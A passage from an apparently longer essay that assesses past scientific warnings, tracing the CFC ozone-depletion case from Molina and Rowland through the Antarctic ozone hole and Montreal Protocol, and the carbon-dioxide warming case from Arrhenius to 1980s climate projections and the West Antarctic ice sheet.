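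The second step was the weakest. Nobody had measured CFCs or any other chlorine compound in the stratosphere, so the amount at each height came entirely from calculation. The calculation treated the atmosphere as a single column and used one mixing rate at each altitude to represent all vertical motion. Scientists knew only roughly how much OH there was to free chlorine from hydrogen chloride. The calculation also included only reactions between gases. Schummer notes that Molina and Rowland knowingly left out reactions on the surfaces of particles because nobody knew anything about them.

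In 1975 two research groups tested the second step by sending up balloons carrying empty containers with valves that opened at chosen heights. The amount of CFC-11 in the samples fell with altitude almost exactly as Molina and Rowland had calculated the year before, which showed that the gas reached the stratosphere and that sunlight was breaking it up there. By 1995, comparisons of emissions with the amount still in the air gave lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12, both within the ranges Molina and Rowland had calculated twenty years earlier.

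In June 1974 the warning was just short of Level 3, a path whose links each have independent support, and the balloon measurements raised it to that level. The part about where CFCs go reached Level 4, because a quantified model had predicted an observation. But a model that is excellent at predicting where a gas goes can still be poor at predicting how much ozone the gas destroys, which was the question governments cared about.

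### Did anyone have a duty to look?

Molina and Rowland finished their analysis in about four months, mostly by reading. Anyone with the right training could have done the same. Schummer uses the case to argue that scientists have a moral duty to look for hazards and warn of them, even hazards they did nothing to create.

Schummer derives this from the duty to rescue. In an example by the philosopher Peter Singer, a passer-by sees somebody drowning in a lake and could save them, but would get their own clothes dirty. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must help, provided that they can recognise the danger, can do something useful about it, and would not run an unreasonable risk. A small child who can't tell drowning from playing has no such duty. Since the duty grows with the ability to foresee harm, and scientists can foresee some harms that nobody else can, Schummer concludes that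 scientists have a special duty to foresee harm.

This duty has limits. Nobody can test every chemical under all possible conditions, so researchers should start where they suspect the greatest harm. They are responsible only for what they could realistically work out, though that includes what they could work out by learning a new subject, as Molina and Rowland did with the atmosphere. Publishing a paper is not enough, since journalists and officials don't read chemistry journals. Schummer also denies that a government office for assessing technology would relieve everyone else of the duty, just as employing a lifeguard doesn't excuse a bystander who watches a swimmer drown on the lifeguard's day off.

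The argument supports a duty to warn more strongly than a duty to search. Once Molina and Rowland had their result, keeping quiet would have been much like walking past someone drowning in a lake. But in 1973 nobody could see any harm, and a duty to search is more like a duty to patrol lakes in case somebody falls in. Rowland's own account also makes the pair less suitable as moral models, because he describes the original question as chiefly of scientific interest. He had proposed the study to the Atomic Energy Commission, which agreed on condition that he took the money from his existing work on radioactivity. A duty to investigate the most suspicious chemicals first might well have led him to study something else, since industry had chosen CFCs for being so harmless. Such a duty would still have given somebody a reason, at some point in forty years, to ask where the gas was going.

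### Spray cans and credible evidence

Rowland gave a press conference at a chemistry meeting in September 1974, and alarming reports followed in the national media. The companies that made and used CFCs set up their own scientific committee, which disputed all four steps and pointed to volcanoes as a natural source of ozone loss. Volcanoes do emit hydrogen chloride, but it dissolves easily in rain, and Rowland later observed that even the huge eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had put no significant amount of it into the stratosphere. DuPont, the largest American producer, said repeatedly that it would stop making CFCs if it saw credible evidence that they did harm, without specifying what evidence would count. The balloon samples were evidently not enough, and because the gases last so long, an observed fall in the ozone layer would have come decades too late to prevent the damage.

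Many shoppers stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and production had dropped sharply by 1976. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and thereby endanger health. The agency could therefore act without proving that CFCs had destroyed any ozone. In December 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential sprays, and Canada, Sweden, Denmark and Norway soon took similar steps.

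CFC propellants in aerosol cans were easy to ban because a pump or another gas could replace them. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioning, foams or solvents, and most other countries did nothing so strict. Still, it shows that a warning could lead to regulation on the strength of a well-supported mechanism alone, because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone when the ban came into force.

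### Four official forecasts

The amended Clean Air Act also required the agency to report to Congress on the ozone layer every two years, so it repeatedly needed new scientific advice. Some of this came from the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The preface to the Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) lists six earlier reports since 1975 on the ozone layer and related matters. The Council's forecasts of the eventual ozone loss from CFCs changed considerably.

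| Year of report | Eventual loss of total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

Jacobs (1980) gives the first two figures in *New assessments of ozone depletion* and adds that half of the 16.5% was expected within thirty years. A British government report from about the same time described the significance of such estimates as doubtful, because scientists understood so little about ozone depletion. The 1982 figure is for a century of CFC use extrapolated from 1977, and the 1984 figure is for emissions held at their 1980 level.

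In 1975 Rowland and Molina had calculated an eventual ozone loss of 15% or 20%. One reason the 1976 figure was lower is chlorine nitrate, a compound that forms when ClO meets nitrogen dioxide. Chlorine can't attack ozone while it is bound in this compound. The early calculations had used a poor value for how fast chlorine nitrate forms, and Molina and Rowland corrected that value themselves.

The next two changes were due in large part to the laboratory results that twice reversed the forecasts for supersonic aircraft. The faster reaction between nitric oxide and HO₂ raised the amount of OH in the models, which made aircraft look harmless. But OH also frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the same revision made CFCs look twice as dangerous. Measurements in 1980 then removed much of the extra OH, which left more of the chlorine in hydrogen chloride and lowered the CFC forecast by roughly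 half or more.

The forecast fell to 2% to 4% because further revisions made the ozone in the models less sensitive to chlorine, and because emissions in 1980 were lower than people had expected before the bans. The committee knew that the forecast would rise again if emissions did. *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in *Reason* magazine, dwells on these fluctuations and points out that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase.

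The forecasts of 1979 to 1984 are the standard example of negative learning. Scientists did more experiments, most of them good, and the conclusion moved away from what turned out to be right. Most of the individual corrections were real improvements, but the models left out reactions on surfaces altogether, and better rates for the reactions they did include could not make up for that. People who keep refining an incomplete model may also become more confident, because the parts they can see are getting better.

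Nobody can compare the long-run percentages directly with events, because governments cut emissions long before the century was up. But the models also implied that existing emissions would cause no global loss for at least twenty years, and observations soon contradicted that. Chemists had made few measurements in the lower stratosphere and hardly any near the poles. In *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008), Paul Crutzen and Michael Oppenheimer conclude that the danger of misleading policymakers is greatest when scientists combine a few observations with a simplified model of a complex system. Climate researchers have described something similar in forecasts for the West Antarctic ice sheet.

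### October at Halley Bay

British scientists had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Their instrument compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects. They were not looking for damage from CFCs, and for years nobody studied the results closely. Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977, and his job was to type in a backlog of handwritten data sheets. According to Science in School (2014), the backlog happened to include the decade in which ozone began to fall.

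In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin published the record in Nature. In the 1960s the October average for total ozone at Halley Bay had been between 300 and 320 Dobson units, compared with a world average of about 300. It began to fall in the late 1970s and was below 200 by 1984. Farman and his colleagues plotted the growth of CFC-11 on the same chart and suggested that chlorine was the cause.

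Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, put the reported drop at about 30% and call it unexpected "in every sense: magnitude, year of onset, geographic region, and seasonality." Chemists had expected a loss of a few per cent, spread across the world over many decades and strongest at an altitude of about 40 km. The Antarctic loss was in the lower stratosphere and recurred every spring. It was also about as far as possible from the northern countries that released most of the CFCs, but this was the easiest part to explain, because air in the lower atmosphere mixes thoroughly between the hemispheres within a couple of years.

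It is only partly true that NASA's satellites had measured the ozone hole for years while a computer threw the readings away because they were impossible according to the models. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on ozone, told this well-known story to the Senate in 2005. *What did NASA know?* (Gavin 2017), a post on the climate blog RealClimate, gives a fuller account. The software flagged values below 180 Dobson units as suspect, because no reading before 1983 had been below 200. But in 1984 NASA's team noticed that the number of flagged values over Antarctica had jumped. They compared them with readings from the ground station at the South Pole, which were a normal 300 or so. The South Pole readings were wrong, because the operators had taken them from the wrong channels of their instrument.

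By December 1984 the NASA team trusted its data enough to submit a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman published first. A Japanese station had also recorded low values in 1982, which few people noticed. The models made a faulty instrument the natural explanation for low readings, though they did not keep everyone from taking the readings seriously. Bad luck and poor communication also delayed recognition of the ozone hole.

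### The missing step

The original chlorine cycle could not have made the hole. Its second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which ultraviolet light produces when it splits ozone. The spring sun over Antarctica is so low that very little ultraviolet light reaches the lower stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there should also have been bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that clouds were releasing the chlorine that destroyed the ozone. During the Antarctic winter, a ring of fast westerly wind called the polar vortex cuts off the air over the continent from the warmer air around it. In the dark, the trapped air cools below −80°C, cold enough for even the stratosphere's traces of water and nitric acid to condense into thin clouds. Explorers had reported such clouds around 1900, but nobody had thought them chemically important.

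On the surface of the cloud particles, the two locked-up forms of chlorine react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air and builds up through the winter. The nitric acid stays in the cloud, and some of the larger particles fall out of the stratosphere and take it with them. This removes the nitrogen dioxide that would otherwise turn ClO back into chlorine nitrate. When the sun returns, ordinary visible light is enough to split the chlorine gas into atoms, and a different cycle begins:

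Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (twice)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

This cycle turns two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine atoms again, and no step requires a free oxygen atom. Bromine, which comes largely from fire extinguishers and a fumigant, takes part in a similar cycle. From late August the cycles remove 1% or 2% of the ozone a day, and by early October almost none is left at altitudes between about 16 and 20 km.

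The polar cycle also helps explain why the loss grew so fast. In the original cycle, ClO reacts with oxygen atoms, so doubling the ClO destroys ozone about twice as fast. In the polar cycle, ClO reacts with itself, and doubling it makes that step about four times as fast. A steady rise in chlorine therefore caused a much steeper rise in ozone loss over Antarctica.

### Two flights from Punta Arenas

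Scientists also proposed two natural explanations. The first was that the circulation had changed and ozone-poor air from below was rising into the polar stratosphere. The second was that a change in natural chemistry linked to the solar cycle, perhaps involving nitrogen oxides, had destroyed the ozone. The unusual cold of the Antarctic springs in the 1980s came after the ozone loss, although some scientists wondered whether it was the cause. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so with less of it the air stayed cold for longer.

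The three theories made different predictions about the air inside the vortex. The wind theory gave no reason to expect unusual amounts of ClO. The nitrogen theory predicted plenty of nitrogen oxides. The cloud theory predicted almost no nitrogen oxides and, at the heights where ozone was disappearing, hundreds of times more ClO than normal gas-phase chemistry allowed.

In 1986 an expedition led by Solomon measured ClO from the ground at McMurdo station and found roughly one part per billion at those heights. In 1987 NASA flew a converted spy plane into the vortex from Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, to measure ClO and ozone together. On 23 August, only a few days after the sun had returned, ClO inside the vortex was already about one part per billion, but there was as much ozone inside as outside. By 16 September ClO was still high and about two-thirds of the ozone had gone. The edge of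 the vortex was ragged that day, so the plane passed in and out of it, and each time ClO rose, ozone fell.

Either flight alone would have been weaker evidence. A single flight in September could have shown only that high ClO and low ozone occur together, and something else might have been causing both. The August flight showed that ClO was high before the ozone started to fall, a sequence that rising air could not easily produce. Meanwhile, laboratory experiments confirmed that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react on ice. Within about two years, the new step had therefore gone from a guess to something near Level 3, and had then been tested in the atmosphere.

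### What the negotiators knew

Diplomats signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the day of the second flight. They could not have known its result. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, says the expedition's first findings came out about two weeks later.

Diplomatic efforts also began before the ozone hole was reported. The United Nations Environment Programme called for a treaty in 1981, and governments signed a framework agreement in Vienna on 22 March 1985, nearly two months before Farman's paper appeared. The agreement committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts. Talks on limits began in late 1986.

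According to Benedick, the case for controls still "rested on unproven scientific theories." Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a decrease, if anything. The best summary available to the negotiators was an international assessment of nearly 1,100 pages by about 150 scientists. Its opening chapter, NOAA's *Introduction and Science Summary*, still refers to harm that scientists had predicted. The hole was widely known by then, but most scientists regarded it as an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have been natural.

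The ozone hole was the size of a continent and almost certainly had some effect on the talks. Douglass and colleagues call it a vivid backdrop, but historians disagree about how much it mattered. Benedick gives more weight to scientific cooperation, patient diplomacy and a change of mind in American industry. In September 1986, an alliance of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. When the British government, for what Benedick considers political reasons, stopped funding the Antarctic research that had found the hole, American chemical companies paid for it instead. They still hoped the research would show that controls were unnecessary, but they wanted to know either way. Opponents within the Reagan administration suggested that people could simply wear hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule that followed helped Benedick's side.

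The Protocol required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century. The evidence came over the next six months. In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss and that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan.

The second finding came partly from analyzing old data month by month. Earlier analyses had pooled all the months and found no trend. Rowland and Neil Harris split the long record from Arosa, in which Johnston had been unable to detect the effect of nuclear tests, into twelve records, one for each month. Ozone there varies much more in winter and spring than in summer and autumn, and averaging across the year had hidden a loss in several autumn and winter months after 1970. The panel then found the same winter decline at all 18 northern stations with records long enough to check.

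Governments tightened the treaty accordingly. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1 January 1996. The list of controlled chemicals has grown from eight to more than ninety.

### Recovery, and a world without the treaty

By 1995, total ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by nearly 10% in winter and spring and 5% in summer and autumn. By then there was also good evidence for the last link, from less ozone to more ultraviolet light at the ground. At the South Pole, a 50% fall in ozone came with a 150% rise in the most harmful ultraviolet wavelengths that reach the surface. On one October day in 1993, a station on the Antarctic Peninsula recorded stronger radiation of this kind than San Diego had at any time that year. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*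 (2025), from an environmental policy institute, lists the effects of such radiation, including skin cancer, cataracts, weaker immune systems and crop damage.

CFC levels in the lower atmosphere have been falling since about 2000, but slowly, because the molecules last so long. The ozone hole still opens every spring, and its size varies with the weather, so its size in a single year doesn't show whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2022 scientific assessment, which the Protocol requires every four years, projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels in about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic. In 2018 researchers found that new emissions of CFC-11 had been coming from eastern Asia since about 2012, which would be a clear breach of the Protocol.

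Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which emissions of CFCs and related bromine compounds grow by 3% a year without any controls. By 2060, October ozone over Antarctica is below 50 Dobson units and there are large losses over the entire globe. A simulation is weaker evidence than an observation, but this one uses chemistry that scientists have since tested in a way they had not by 1984, and its assumed 3% growth is well below the 9% of the early 1970s.

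The warning therefore gets more than one verdict. It is vindicated for the upper stratosphere, where ozone fell at 35 to 40 km, where and how Molina and Rowland said it would. For the Antarctic, the verdict is "right harm, wrong path", because chlorine from CFCs did destroy the ozone, but the size, place, season and chemistry of the loss all differed from the prediction. Most of the cancers and ruined crops that a much thinner ozone layer would have caused count as averted, and this is one of the few cases where good evidence supports that verdict.

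### How much the detail helped

Without the detail, the warning would probably have failed, because nobody would have restricted an industry worth billions over a vague claim that spray cans might harm the atmosphere. Molina and Rowland made a prediction that a balloon could test within a year, and they named two molecules, so governments knew what to restrict. Their work also helped when the theory failed. Farman and his colleagues plotted CFC-11 beside their ozone readings because of the 1974 paper, and the pilots in 1987 measured ClO because it was the active link in the chain of reactions. Without that work, the fall in October ozone over Antarctica might have puzzled meteorologists for years.

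But the same detail led people to look in the wrong place. Chemists expected the first ozone losses in the upper stratosphere, far in the future, so they had little reason to study the lower stratosphere at the poles. Farman, quoted in the comments under Gavin's post, said the theoretical chemists "really had no idea what the real Antarctic atmosphere was like". The shrinking forecasts also made it easier for governments to wait, as did industry's opposition, the cost of substitutes and a loss of public interest after the spray-can bans. During the delay, between 1979 and 1987, the concentration of CFC-11, which takes about fifty years to break down, rose by nearly half, from 170 to 250 parts per trillion.

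The warning was useful mostly because its causal chain traced the harm to CFCs. Cutting them was sound advice whichever way the chlorine destroyed the ozone, because both paths begin with CFCs. The warning's main weakness was its percentages, which seemed to show how fast to cut but were only as reliable as the list of reactions used to calculate them. Molina and Rowland had pointed out a gap in that list in 1974. An official would have had a more accurate picture by reading the later forecast of 2% to 4% as the effect of the known reactions, with the effect of the unknown ones still to be added, rather than as the likely loss.

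The Protocol's 50% cut reflected those forecasts. By the 1974 calculation, constant emissions would eventually have raised CFCs to between 10 and 30 times their level at the time, so half those emissions would still have raised them to between 5 and 15 times that level. Scientists calculated after 1987 that even holding chlorine at its existing level would make the Antarctic hole permanent, so a 50% cut was far too weak. The weak limit did little lasting damage because the negotiators had provided for regular scientific reviews and for changes to the limits, and they used both within three years.

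## Carbon dioxide and climate, 1896 to 1988: a mechanism known long before the warming was seen

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs. The process took longer for carbon dioxide, the gas that coal, oil and natural gas give off when they burn. In 1896 a Swedish chemist calculated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide increased. A committee of American scientists arrived at roughly the modern estimate of that warming in 1979, and the first climate treaty followed in 1992.

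Climate is a limited comparison for new technologies because people had been burning coal for centuries before anyone worked out, ahead of the harm, what it might do to the climate. Scientists could look up how much coal the mines had sold, measure the carbon dioxide in the air and study how it was already keeping the planet warm. Nobody who warns about a machine before it exists has data like these. This matters because some people, including the economist Tyler Cowen, cite climate models as an example of what warnings about AI lack.

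### A number for doubled carbon dioxide

Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. In 1859 John Tyndall, a physicist at the Royal Institution in London, began sending such heat through a tube filled with one gas after another and measuring how much came out. Oxygen and nitrogen, which make up nearly all of the air, let almost all of it through. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorbed a good deal, though the air contains little of either. Tyndall suggested that changes in the amounts of these gases might explain the ice ages.

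Svante Arrhenius took up that idea in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), after lively arguments about ice ages at the Physical Society in Stockholm. He used an American astronomer's measurements of infrared radiation to work out how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb each part of the infrared. He then calculated the temperature at which the ground would lose as much heat as it gained, for each season and each ten-degree band of latitude. He also allowed for the feedback that warmer air holds more water vapour, which absorbs more heat.

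Doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the ground by about 5°C near the equator and 6°C in the far north. Arrhenius noticed that when the gas increases by equal ratios, the temperature rises by roughly equal steps. In modern notation:

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here C₀ and C are the old and new concentrations, and S is the warming from a doubling, now called climate sensitivity. With an S of 6.05°C, the result for 60° to 70° north, the formula gives 3.5°C for a 50% increase, the same figure as in the table Arrhenius calculated by hand. Under the formula, each extra ton of carbon dioxide warms the Earth a little less than the one before, but it always adds some warming.

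Arrhenius was not worried. The geologist Arvid Högbom, whom he quoted at length, estimated that a year's coal burning added about a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air. At that rate a doubling would take a thousand years, and Högbom thought the weathering of rocks was removing about as much as industry put in. Arrhenius later wrote that people in cold countries could look forward to a better climate. He described a causal path and gave a number, but he named no harm, so he had not issued a warning by the definition used here.

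Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, was the first to connect the theory with an observed rise in temperature. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that people had added 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years and that three-quarters of it was still there. He calculated that this was warming the world by 0.003°C a year. In the records of 200 weather stations he found a rise of 0.005°C a year, so carbon dioxide could account for a little over half of the warming.

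*The Sky is Rising!* (2011), a commentary in a collection edited by David Archer and Raymond Pierrehumbert, credits Callendar with carbon dioxide figures very close to those later measured in air trapped in old ice. His temperature record has also held up. But he was probably wrong to connect the two, because human influence on the climate did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s. His forecasts for carbon dioxide were far too low because he assumed that emissions would stay constant, and they grew exponentially. Like Arrhenius, he thought a little warming would do no harm, and he hoped it would hold off the next ice age.

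### Two good objections

Few experts took up the idea. People had long believed that human activity might alter a local climate but could hardly affect the balance of the whole planet (Weart 2018, *The Public and Climate*). There were also two good scientific reasons to doubt the idea.

The Swedish physicist Knut Ångström raised one objection in 1900. His assistant had passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and then removed a third of the gas, and the amount that got through hardly changed. The gas seemed to be absorbing nearly all it could already, in which case adding more to the atmosphere would do nothing. Water vapour also absorbs many of the same wavelengths.

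But the atmosphere, unlike a tube of gas, gets thinner, colder and drier with height. Carbon dioxide absorbs radiation from the ground and emits it again, up and down, layer after layer. The radiation that escapes to space comes from the highest layers that still contain enough of the gas to matter. If people add more carbon dioxide, the escaping radiation comes from higher up, where the air is colder and therefore radiates less. The Earth then gains more heat than it loses, and the surface and the air below warm until the two balance again. This happens no matter how much radiation the lower air absorbs.

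The warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is easy to estimate. On average the Earth radiates to space as if from a height of about 5 km, and doubling the carbon dioxide raises that height by about 150 metres. Air cools by about 6.5°C for each kilometre of height, so the air at the new level is at first about 1°C too cold to radiate away all the heat the Earth absorbs. The ground and the air above it must warm by about 1°C to restore the balance. Feedbacks such as water vapour then add to this warming.

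In 1956 the American physicist Gilbert Plass did the calculation layer by layer, with an early computer and much better measurements of absorption. He correctly found that the effect was not saturated, and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3.6°C of warming. But his figure rested on a shortcut. *The Sky is Rising!* points out that Plass, like Callendar, held the air temperature fixed while calculating the ground temperature, and that neither used the water vapour feedback that Arrhenius had worked out decades earlier.

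The other objection was that the sea would absorb the excess, since it contains about fifty times as much carbon as the air. In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess, of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, used radioactive carbon to estimate that a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air for about ten years before the sea absorbs it. This seemed to confirm the objection.

However, most carbon dioxide molecules that enter the sea replace others that leave it. The chemistry of seawater limits the net uptake, because carbon dioxide dissolves by reacting with carbonate, and surface water contains a limited amount of carbonate. When atmospheric carbon dioxide increases by 10%, the carbon in surface water increases by only about 1%. Surface water also takes centuries to mix with the deep ocean. Revelle and Suess described the chemical limit in the same paper but did not fully work out its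 consequences. Other researchers did so within a couple of years. Callendar, an amateur, had assumed from the start that the ocean turned over slowly.

Charles Keeling, also at Scripps, settled the question by measuring carbon dioxide in the air. In March 1958 he began a continuous record on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, far from factories and forests. The first readings were around 315 parts per million, and within a few years the concentration was clearly rising. It has since passed 425. Roughly half of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air.

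For a long time scientists disagreed about what happened to the half of emitted carbon dioxide that did not stay in the air. In the early 1980s the ecologist George Woodwell thought that deforestation was adding between 1.8 and 4.7 billion tons of carbon a year, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences compromised on 2 billion. Later estimates indicate that plants and soils absorbed a net 1.7 billion tons a year in that decade, so the committee was wrong even about the direction. A mistake of that kind had reversed the forecast for supersonic aircraft, but it did much less damage here because Keeling had measured the carbon dioxide in the air directly, and his measurements did not depend on knowing how much forests absorbed or released.

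### One column of air, and nine scientists at a summer meeting

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at an American government laboratory, published the first sound calculation of how the ground and the air warm together. Their model represented the whole world as a single column of air. Each layer absorbed and gave off radiation, and heat moved upwards wherever the temperature fell too steeply with height. They kept relative humidity constant, so warmer air held more water vapour. Doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the ground by 2.4°C. When they kept the amount of water vapour constant instead, the ground warmed by 1.3°C, so the added water vapour nearly doubled the warming.

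The model also predicted that the stratosphere would cool while the ground warmed, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. Satellites and balloons have since measured the cooling. Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, but the upper stratosphere kept cooling after ozone there had stopped falling.

In July 1979 President Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuels from coal and shale. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald objected in the *Washington Post* that these would release more carbon dioxide than the fuels they replaced. MacDonald had just led a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which found that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the world by 2°C to 3°C. A senator asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance, and Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, hurriedly assembled eight colleagues to assess how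 well anyone could predict the effect of more carbon dioxide on the climate.

Charney's group compared the results of two teams with three-dimensional models and added a margin for possible errors in the models, mainly in how they treated clouds. They concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would most probably warm the world by about 3°C, within a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. They looked for anything that would make the warming negligible but were "unable to find any overlooked or underestimated physical effects" large enough. They thought the oceans might delay the warming by several decades. They could not predict which regions would become wetter or drier, or how the changes would affect people.

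By then the path from coal to a warmer world was at Level 3, since each link had independent support and the models were starting to produce testable predictions. The path from a warmer world to harm was barely at Level 2. JASON cautioned in its summary that warming would "not necessarily lead to improved living conditions everywhere", which suggests that some readers expected improvement.

### An ice age in figures

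In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, had published an equally precise warning of global cooling caused by aerosols, the fine particles of dust, smoke and sulphate that reflect sunlight back to space. They calculated that quadrupling the aerosols would cool the Earth by as much as 3.5°C, and that a few years of this could set off an ice age. Doubling the carbon dioxide, by their calculation, would warm the Earth by only 0.8°C.

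The warning had a real mechanism, since sulphate from power stations does cool the Earth. It failed partly because its estimate of the cooling was too high and its model gave carbon dioxide far too little effect. Schneider recognised both problems within a few years. The warning also failed because rain washes most particles out of the air in a week or two, whereas carbon dioxide accumulates for centuries. To keep four times as many particles in the air, people would have to keep emitting four times as much, but rich countries cut their sulphur emissions to reduce smog and acid rain.

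In 1971, the precision of the figures gave readers no reason to trust the work of Manabe and Wetherald over this paper. The temperature record favoured this paper's mistaken ice age calculation, since the world seemed to have been cooling for decades. Checks by other researchers were a better guide. Independent groups kept finding that carbon dioxide would cause substantial warming, while the ice age calculation failed almost at once. Thomas Peterson and two colleagues later counted the relevant papers from 1965 to 1979 and found 44 that pointed to warming and 7 that pointed to cooling.

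### Seventeen projections against the thermometer

A forecast of warming can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the forecaster assumed. A model with perfect physics would still have predicted too much warming if the forecaster had expected 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, as some did (RealClimate 2019).

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested the two separately. They took 17 projections that scientists had published between 1970 and 2001 and compared each with what happened afterwards, up to 2017 at the latest. First they compared the trends in temperature. Then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that changes in greenhouse gases and aerosols trap. They expressed this as the warming that a doubling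 of carbon dioxide would imply:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on temperature alone, and 14 were consistent after the correction for forcing.

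Eight projections failed at least one test. Four came from James Hansen's group at NASA, one from 1981 and three from 1988. The others came from the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell, Rasool and Schneider, the economist William Nordhaus, and Schneider with Starley Thompson.

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | consistent | too high |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | too low | too low |
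| Nordhaus, 1977 | too high | consistent |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | too high | consistent |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 2a | too low | consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | too high | consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | too high | consistent |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | too low | too high |
| The other nine | consistent | consistent |

Only Rasool and Schneider were too low on both tests. Their paper did project slight warming, since the ice age depended on a large increase in aerosols. Hansen's scenario C assumed drastic cuts in emissions. Its second failure, on the ratio, probably reflects a weakness in the test more than in the model, because the ratio is unreliable when forcing has stopped rising but the oceans are still warming in response.

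Scenario B from 1988 is the best known, because Hansen presented it to Congress as the most plausible future. It overestimated the warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include CFCs. If warming is proportional to forcing, the model was about 20% too sensitive (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21), which is within the margin of error. Critics were right that the forecast was too hot, but the model's physics was mostly sound.

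The results are good, though slightly weaker than "14 out of 17" suggests. Wide error bars make the tests easier to pass, and the real forcing is uncertain, mainly because of aerosols. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests, so the correction raised some scores and lowered others. Several models from the 1970s got the temperature right because their errors cancelled. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low.

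Still, in 1970 the recent temperature record gave forecasters little reason to expect warming, yet most of these forecasts got the direction right and the amount roughly right. The warning about CFCs reached Level 4 only in predicting where the gas would go, while these forecasts reached it in predicting the amount of warming, the quantity that mattered most to governments. The claim that burning fossil fuels would warm the world is vindicated.

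### Ice that rests below sea level

In 1978 John Mercer, a glaciologist at Ohio State University, warned that warming from carbon dioxide could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by about 5 metres. Most of the sheet rests on rock below sea level, and floating ice shelves at its edges hold back the glaciers behind them. Mercer argued that warm summers would destroy the shelves and the glaciers would then flow faster into the sea. He expected carbon dioxide to double in about fifty years if fuel use kept growing at the same rate, and thought this could be enough to start the process. He said an early sign would be the breakup of shelves along the Antarctic Peninsula, from north to south.

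Mercer described in detail how the ice sheet could collapse and gave a way to check it, but he could not say how long the collapse would take once it had begun. Opening a workshop on the subject in 1982, Revelle said that people could no doubt adapt if the ice took several hundred years to disintegrate, but that a large rise in sea level within a century could be a real problem. The participants concluded that the sheet was highly unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years and might take about a thousand. Revelle estimated that sea level would rise by a total of 70 cm over the next century, below earlier estimates of 144 to 217 cm.

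For the next twenty years scientists became, if anything, less worried. Around 2000 the standard forecast was that Antarctica would gain ice during the twenty-first century because of heavier snowfall, which now looks like a case of negative learning. But the northern ice shelves of the Peninsula were already breaking up. Larsen A collapsed in 1995 and much of Larsen B in 2002, and the glaciers behind them sped up, as Mercer had predicted. Satellites then showed that West Antarctica was losing ice quickly. Most of the loss is along the Amundsen Sea rather than on the Peninsula, and its main cause is warm seawater melting the shelves from below, whereas Mercer had been thinking mainly of warm air.

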